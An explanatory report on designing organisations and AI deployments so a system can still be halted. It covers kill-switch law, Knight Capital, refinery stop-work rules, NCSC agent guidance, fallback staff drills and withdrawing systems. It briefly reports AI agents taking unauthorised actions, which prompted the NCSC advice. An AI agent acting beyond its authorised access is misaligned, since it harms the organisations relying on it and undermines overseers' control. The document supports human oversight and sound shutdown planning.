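Copies of a model that its developer doesn't control are harder to halt. Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it works, so anyone with suitable computers can run it. SB 1047 covered only derivatives that the developer controlled. The Kill Switch Act would let the secretary consider how companies release weights, but its orders would go to companies that offer a model as a service. Charlotte Wilson of the security company Check Point told ITPro that AI runs on phones, laptops and many networks, and "you'd have to find all of it" before shutting it down. Perez's power over cloud companies would reach copies on rented servers, but not those on private machines.

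When deployers run their own copies of a model, a government has less power to stop it, but the deployers can benefit. A benefits office that runs its own copy can stop it without asking the provider, and can keep working when the provider has to withdraw its service.

People and organisations that depend on an AI system may be unable to cope with a halt, even one that is lawful, secure and complete. Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio told ITPro that work built around a model could be disrupted overnight. Darren Guccione of Keeper Security said small companies are more exposed because they are more likely to depend on the same few models. Paul's question about prescriptions raises the same concern. A pharmacy's software may be harmless, but if it relies on a large model that the government shuts down, the pharmacy loses the software too.

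The Kill Switch Act would have the secretary consider requiring companies to be able to move dependent work to a backup system or an earlier version of the model. That could help if the fault is new. If the earlier version has the same fault, or the order covers both versions, the pharmacy needs people who can check prescriptions without either version. An official who knows that pharmacies have no such people may decide not to give the order, so the government can lose its power to stop a model in the same way the benefits director did.

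## Designs that keep a halt possible

Over four years, the benefits office lost the option to halt its AI process, and nobody was responsible for keeping that option. Most of the designs that could have preserved it come from older industries such as oil refining, car making and share trading. Organisations have much less experience of using them with AI.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On 1 August 2012 the American stockbroker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million because its staff took 45 minutes to stop a faulty program. These details come from *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American share trading. Knight accepted the order without admitting or denying its findings.

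The program took customers' orders, split them into smaller ones and sent those to the exchanges. It still contained an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg relied on a counter to detect when it had filled a customer's order. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not test whether Power Peg still worked.

In July 2012 Knight wrote new code to replace Power Peg for a New York Stock Exchange scheme that began on 1 August. The new code reused the marker that had once switched Power Peg on. Knight installed the code on its eight servers in stages, but a technician missed one server and nobody checked the installation.

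When the market opened, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. The eighth ran Power Peg, which had no working counter and kept sending orders. Knight traded 397 million shares from 212 customer orders.

Knight's systems sent staff 97 e-mails about a Power Peg error before the market opened, but the messages were not designed as alerts, and nobody acted on them. After the market opened, senior staff saw a huge position building up in an account with a $2 million limit. The limit was not connected to anything that could block an order.

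Knight had no procedure for halting the program and no guidance on when to disconnect it from the market. Its technology team searched for the fault while the program kept trading. In one attempted repair, the team removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, and those servers began running Power Peg too.

Staged installation and rollback are standard ways to make a change easy to undo, and Knight used both. Staging helped little because the orders that set off the fault did not arrive until 1 August, when the new code was supposed to be on every server. The rollback failed because the old code was safe only while no order carried the reused marker. The benefits office could make a similar mistake by reinstalling last year's software after parliament has changed the rules.

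Knight was not in compulsory continuation, because it could have disconnected the program and its customers could presumably have used other brokers. But it was losing an average of about 10 million dollars a minute, and nobody had decided beforehand when to give up on a repair and disconnect.

### Kill functions in trading

An American rule already required brokers to have automatic controls that block erroneous orders and orders beyond a set financial limit. Knight paid $12 million to settle the SEC's first case under the rule (SEC, 2013). The law firm WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC* recommends that other brokers use controls that halt a system when it behaves abnormally. Knight had such an automatic shutdown for some strategies of one trading group, but not for the program that failed.

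Since 2018, European Union rules have required firms that trade by algorithm to have a "kill functionality", which can immediately cancel all their unexecuted orders on every exchange. Firms must also know which algorithm sent each order, so that they can stop one algorithm without stopping the rest. Exchanges must have a similar function.

A kill function cannot reverse completed trades, such as those that caused Knight's loss. It also has to come with a way to stop the algorithm from sending new orders. Neither the American nor the European rules require firms to publish how often they use these controls, so outsiders cannot easily tell how many losses the controls have prevented or how many halts were mistakes.

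Automatic halts suit trading because a firm is usually safer sending no orders than sending wrong ones. At the benefits office, automatically halting all payments would be dangerous, but automatically pausing cuts to them would do little harm.

### Permission to stop

Five days after Knight's loss, workers at Chevron's refinery in Richmond, California, found a small leak in a pipe. Chevron kept the unit running, and the pipe failed and caught fire. Nineteen workers narrowly escaped death. Investigators found that Chevron should have shut the unit down as soon as workers detected the leak, according to ISHN's *Chevron could have prevented Richmond refinery accident*.

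Chevron's workers already had the right to stop an operation they thought unsafe. But surveys showed they were reluctant to use it, and federal investigators found that managers encouraged people to keep units running despite hazardous leaks, according to *Chevron Management Failures Led to Massive August 2012 Explosion in Richmond* in the East Bay Express.

Giving everybody the right to stop a process can also mean that nobody uses it. Perez describes a man who died ten days after he fell at the bottom of an escalator in a Massachusetts station in February 2026. As his shirt tightened around his throat, people walked past for more than 20 minutes without pressing the marked stop button, until a transit employee stopped the escalator.

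California adopted a new refinery rule in 2017. Its text, published by the California Department of Industrial Relations, gives workers different powers depending on how much a halt would disrupt:

- Any worker, including a contractor's, may refuse a task that could reasonably result in death or serious harm.
- Any worker may recommend that the operator in charge of a unit shut it down.
- The qualified operator in charge may shut down all or part of the unit.

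The employer must record every recommendation and every shutdown. Regulators can ask for these records and could compare how often workers recommend a shutdown with how often one follows. This would be better evidence than the existence of a procedure, since Chevron also had one.

The federal Chemical Safety Board had recommended that workers and their representatives be able to stop work they perceived as unsafe until the employer resolved the problem or the regulator stepped in, according to its *Status Change Summary*. California's version is weaker because a unit keeps running if the operator rejects a recommendation to stop it.

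United Steelworkers' *Stop Work Authority* (2022), a union guide, warns that managers may retaliate against people who stop work. California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 966* (2026) explains that employers in California may not dismiss someone for refusing work that breaks safety standards and creates a real hazard to that person or their colleagues. A dismissed worker can claim lost wages. But this protection does not mention hazards to people outside the workplace. The harm from a benefits system falls on those people, so a clerk who refuses to send out a wrongful benefit cut would need a different protection.

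An oil industry association sued over the refinery rule in 2019, and in a 2024 settlement the state agreed to propose changes, including to the rules on worker participation. A union-backed bill, SB 966, would have written the existing participation rules and stop-work procedures into statute. The association called the bill largely redundant, but objected that it would let unions choose which workers take part in safety programmes. The bill went to the Assembly's inactive file on 31 August 2026, according to CalMatters' *SB 966* (2026).

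Toyota's factories make raising the alarm a smaller decision. A worker who notices a problem pulls a cord or presses a button to call a team leader. The line keeps moving until the car reaches a fixed point, and stops there only if the two of them have not solved the problem. Small stocks of cars between sections keep one stop from immediately halting the whole factory. The worker therefore only has to be sure that something needs attention. Toyota's reputation for quality is weak evidence that the cord itself helps, since the company does many other things differently.

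In a benefits office, a clerk could hold a doubtful cut to a tenant's benefits for two days and call the appeals officer, who could extend the hold to every similar case. Tenants would be paid as before during the hold. This costs little if most holds are short, but the office has to record them, or clerks may correct the same fault for years without the director knowing.

### Limits set in advance and approvals that expire

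Before it has a failure to defend, an organisation can decide what evidence would make it stop the system. Suppose one clerk at the benefits office checks 100 randomly chosen awards by hand each month, without seeing the system's answers. Normally 2% of the system's awards are wrong. The office agrees that if the clerk finds six or more errors in a month, it will pause all benefit cuts until somebody has explained the errors.

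If nothing has changed, a sample will contain six or more errors about 1.5% of the time, or roughly once in five years. If the payday fault raises the error rate to 8% in a month with five paydays, the sample has an 82% chance of triggering the hold. The chance of catching the fault in at least one of the first two such months is about 97%.

This costs one clerk's wages and gives that clerk regular practice in deciding cases. It is much weaker against a fault that affects one household in a thousand, even if the harm is severe. The office would need another trigger for such faults, such as any eviction caused by a wrongful cut.

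If an approval expires on a set date, the process stops unless somebody decides to continue it. California's refinery rule requires this for "hot work" such as welding, whose permits must state the dates and times when the work may take place. The benefits office could let its approval of automated cuts expire every six months. Its approval of payments should not expire this way, because officials would have to renew it, whatever they thought of the system, or leave tenants without money.

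Regular renewal can become a formality. Brokers' chief executives had to certify every year that their controls complied with the market access rule. Four months before the disaster, Knight's chief executive signed a certificate that the firm had "processes" for complying, which was not what the rule required, and did not notice the mistake. More seriously, Knight had never considered in its reviews what would happen if its order program malfunctioned. A renewal is more useful if it depends on new evidence, such as a recent sample of awards or the result of a stop drill.

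### Stopping agents

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published interim advice on AI agents on 20 August 2026, after several incidents in which AI systems took unauthorised actions. Formal guidance will replace it, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*.

The NCSC wants organisations to be able to "pull the plug" on an agent immediately. Turner, in *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security*, describes several measures that would make this easier:

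| Measure | How it helps with a halt |
| --- | --- |
| Controls that quickly cut network access and the link to the model | The agent loses the means to act even if its own program does not stop |
| A separate identity for each agent | Staff can withdraw one agent's access and leave the others running |
| Passwords and access keys with the shortest workable lifetime | The agent's access ends by itself unless somebody or something renews it |
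| Named people responsible for the agent | Whoever notices a problem knows whom to call |
| Protected logs of what the agent did | Staff can work out which tasks it left unfinished |
| First trials in office hours | More people are there to notice a fault and stop the agent |

Short-lived access makes an agent's approval expire only if the renewal can fail. If a program renews the agent's keys automatically every hour, the agent keeps its access until somebody intervenes.

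In May the NCSC summarised guidance it had written with agencies in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United States. The summary advised organisations to decide who can stop an agent before deploying it, and to start with tightly limited pilots, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*. The full version, the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), adds that organisations should consider reducing or eliminating low-value repetitive work before giving it to an agent. For example, if an office drops a pointless form, it doesn't need an agent to process the form or a fallback for when that agent is stopped.

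These measures are sensible, but they come from security agencies and mainly concern agents that misbehave. According to Turner, the August advice covers cutting an agent off and investigating what it did. An organisation that follows all of it could stop its agent in seconds but still have nobody to do the agent's work.

A pilot can also help with that. If the benefits office automates one district and keeps the old method in the others, it can send practised caseworkers to the first district if the system fails. It loses this advantage when it automates the last district, so that step needs a stricter test than the earlier ones. A pilot also has to run long enough to include the difficult cases. One that covered only a calendar month with four paydays would have missed the benefits office's fault.

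### A second supplier and a tested exit

The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025, requires them to have a documented plan for leaving any technology supplier whose service supports a critical function. They must review the plan periodically and test it "sufficiently". The contract must also provide for a transition period in which the supplier keeps the service running while the firm moves off it.

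To test the plan, managers might read through it in a meeting, or the bank might move a copy of its data to another supplier and run a day's work there. The second kind of test costs far more, but it can reveal records that do not transfer or a task that nobody listed, like the function AccComp's managers dropped as a luxury. A contract with a second supplier is only the first step in an exit. The Pentagon had contracts with three other AI companies and still took 220 days to stop using Claude.

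A second supplier is most useful when the first one fails, raises its price or has to withdraw its product, and less useful against a fault in the customer's own instructions. If the benefits office told both suppliers to count wages by calendar month, both systems would make the payday error, and switching between them would not let the office pay weekly earners correctly.

### Staff who can still do the work

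Under California's refinery rule, an employer that wants to reduce staffing for more than 90 days must first have a team assess the change in writing, with workers taking part. The refinery manager must then certify that the assessment is accurate. A similar rule at the benefits office would have required someone to write down, before cutting caseworkers' posts, who would decide claims if the system stopped. It might not have applied to the gradual losses unless it also covered posts left empty after people retired.

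The refinery rule also bars employers from rejecting a recommendation from their safety reviews as infeasible solely because of cost.

Staff need to practise on real or realistic cases without the system, because assessments on paper do not keep their skills fresh. The cases should include difficult ones, since a clerk who practises only on simple claims will be least prepared for the cases that go wrong. The office could combine this practice with the monthly sample by rotating the checking among all its clerks.

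Drills can also cause harm. In October 2011 Knight ran a weekend disaster-recovery exercise. One trading desk mistakenly kept using the test data when the market opened on Monday, and Knight lost nearly $7.5 million. A drill therefore needs to end with someone confirming that the real data and settings are back.

### A stop drill at the benefits office

Suppose the benefits office has repaired the payday fault and increased its staff to 20 clerks, who should be able to decide the 2,000 most urgent of its 10,000 monthly cases. The director sets aside two days for a drill to find out whether the office could now stop the system. The staff practise on a copy while the live system keeps running, so a mistake cannot leave a tenant without rent money.

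**Who orders the halt.** An office can rehearse a halt by having its appeals officer report an imaginary fault in how the system treats sick pay. The officer may hold all cuts for five working days without asking anyone. The director may halt the whole system, and a deputy may do so if the director does not answer within an hour. They then have to reach the supplier and the ministry. If the supplier's emergency number belongs to someone who left last year, and it takes four hours to find a person who can stop the model, the office can put a response time into the next contract.

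The office first suspends benefit cuts, then stops the model from making new decisions, and leaves the payment file running. For households already receiving benefit, it repeats the last correct payment. During the drill, it sends a test payment to its own account without a decision behind it, to check whether the payment software accepts it. A lawyer confirms beforehand that the office may pay people this way and for how long.

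**What happens to pending cases.** The staff sort them by how far each has got.

| Position of the case when the system stops | What the office does |
| --- | --- |
| New claim, no decision | A clerk decides it if it is urgent. The office tells the other claimants how long they may have to wait |
| Increase decided, letter not sent | The office checks that the fault does not affect it, then sends the letter |
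| Cut decided, letter not sent | The office holds the letter and repeats the last correct payment |
| Cut announced, payment not yet made | The office repeats the last correct payment and writes to the tenant again |
| Payment already at the bank | The office lets it through and makes up any shortfall afterwards |
| Appeal in progress | The appeals officer decides the case by hand, if the law allows it, and does not return it to the model |

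Somebody also has to warn the school-meals office and the fraud team, which use the same records and might otherwise act on wrong incomes.

**How many cases the clerks can do.** Each clerk should manage 100 cases a month, or about five a day, so 20 clerks should finish 200 in two days. If they finish only 130, the office could decide 1,300 cases a month at that rate, leaving 700 urgent ones undecided. The office would then need 31 clerks, faster clerks or a narrower definition of "urgent".

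A supervisor then checks the clerks' decisions. If 13 of the 130 are wrong, their error rate is 10%, which is higher than the 6% error rate in a sample of the system's decisions at which the office had agreed to hold all cuts. A halt might still be right, because the clerks' errors may be smaller or easier to correct. But the director should not assume that decisions made by hand are better, and the next training session should cover the clerks' errors.

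The office gives the decision to restart to a senior official who did not choose the system, and asks the appeals officer for a written opinion. Robodebt resumed after a favourable report from an Ombudsman whom officials had misled, so the senior official needs direct access to the evidence. The supplier must show that the repaired model gets a set of old sick-pay cases right. Before the model runs again, clerks have to enter the decisions they made by hand, or it may overwrite them. The system then restarts in one district for a full payment cycle, and the trigger for holding cuts remains in force.

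A two-day drill cannot show whether the clerks would cope for six months as they tired and the backlog grew. It also cannot reproduce angry landlords or a minister who wants the system back on. The office could learn more by having one district decide its real claims by hand for a week, with the system's results available as a check.

### Withdrawing a system for good

In *AI Debris*, Frimpong (2026) argues that an AI system can keep doing harm after an organisation withdraws it. Staff may continue to use its categories, its errors may remain in the records, and there may be nobody responsible for compensating the people it hurt. Frimpong calls what remains "AI debris" and proposes a thirteen-step protocol for removing it that lists the documents an auditor should ask for at each step.

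Someone first defines what would justify a withdrawal and signs the decision. The organisation then preserves the system's outputs and logs, records what people actually used it for, and investigates its failures. It checks whether the system has corrupted other records, whether staff still follow routines built around it, and whether they can still do the work themselves. It has to give people a way to challenge old decisions, and name an officer responsible for the remaining harm. Finally, it makes repairs, communicates with the public and draws lessons for future purchases.

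The benefits office would need most of this. If it deleted the model, the wrong monthly incomes would still be in the households' records, and the school-meals office would still have copies.

Nobody has tested the protocol, and neither of the two systems Frimpong uses to illustrate the problem went through it. Amazon's abandoned recruitment tool learned to mark down applications that contained the word "women's", but Frimpong acknowledges that there is no public evidence of how it affected hiring afterwards. The Dutch childcare benefits scandal is better documented. The tax authority wrongly accused about 26,000 families of fraud, and by 2021 fewer than half of the recognised victims had received redress. This supports Frimpong's claim that the harm outlasts the system, but it doesn't show that the protocol's thirteen steps would have reduced that harm.

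Frimpong also doubts that organisations would adopt the protocol voluntarily, because they would have to record evidence that others could use against them. An honest organisation would take on that risk while its competitors avoided it. Frimpong therefore suggests that regulators or large customers should require the protocol, and that the law should protect people who report failures in good faith. The law would have to protect these people without hiding the failures, or victims could lack the evidence they need for a claim.

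The order of the protocol's steps is a problem for an organisation in compulsory continuation. Step 6 checks whether staff can still do the work, and step 10 deals with retraining and gaps in the service, but the director needs both answers before signing the withdrawal. Frimpong's test for lost skill, which is whether staff could competently do the original task today without the system, is a good one. An office should apply it every year while the system is still running.

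### Do drills and spare staff cancel the savings?

A finance director could fairly object that all this preparation spends the wages the office bought the system to save. This is true of a full fallback. In the earlier example, automation cut the office from 100 clerks to 10 and saved 4.32 million euros a year, so keeping all 100 would use up the entire saving.

Keeping 20 clerks costs 480,000 euros more than keeping 10, or 11% of the saving. Two drills a year for 20 clerks take 80 working days, or about 17,500 euros in wages. The supplier may charge for its part, and the drills take the clerks away from other work, but practice still costs much less than keeping the clerks. An office that already pays for spare clerks should test whether they can do the job.

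Between drills, the ten additional clerks could spend their time deciding sampled cases by hand. They could check about 1,000 a month, a tenth of all the office's decisions. This would keep them in practice and let them find smaller faults than a sample of 100 can reveal.

For some organisations, preparation will still not be worth the cost, because a fault would do little harm or customers could easily go elsewhere. A company whose software recommends films, for example, can let its fallback disappear. There is a strong case for a small practised team when people need a service on a particular day, and the office should include the team's wages in the system's price when it compares bids. If the system is worth buying only when those wages are left out, the saving comes from leaving tenants to bear the risk.

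### Needless and hostile halts

If a process is easy to stop, people will sometimes stop it when it is working properly. A nervous clerk may misread a case, an angry employee may want to embarrass the director, and an outsider may steal a password. If approvals expire, an opponent of the system can also stop it by not signing.

Most of the known cases show the opposite failure. Chevron's workers, the people at the Massachusetts station and most pilots on unstable approaches did not stop when they could have. But disasters lead to investigations, whereas a needless ten-minute halt at a factory seldom does, so these cases can't show which mistake is more common.

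An organisation can limit the damage from mistaken stops by putting stricter controls on the stops that could do more harm. A clerk at the benefits office can hold one cut for two days, which at worst causes a small overpayment. The appeals officer can hold all cuts for five working days. Stopping the payment file could leave thousands of tenants without rent money, so two people should have to confirm that order separately.

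Requiring two people to stop a process also causes delay, which would have been expensive at Knight. Where a process can do great harm in minutes and stopping it is fairly safe, one person or an automatic limit should be able to stop it, and restarting it should require a second person. The delay is worth accepting where stopping is the greater danger, as with the payment file.

Punishing people for honest mistakes would discourage the halts an organisation needs. The organisation can still investigate someone who repeatedly stops a sound process, provided it records the reasons for each halt and the warnings it chose to ignore.
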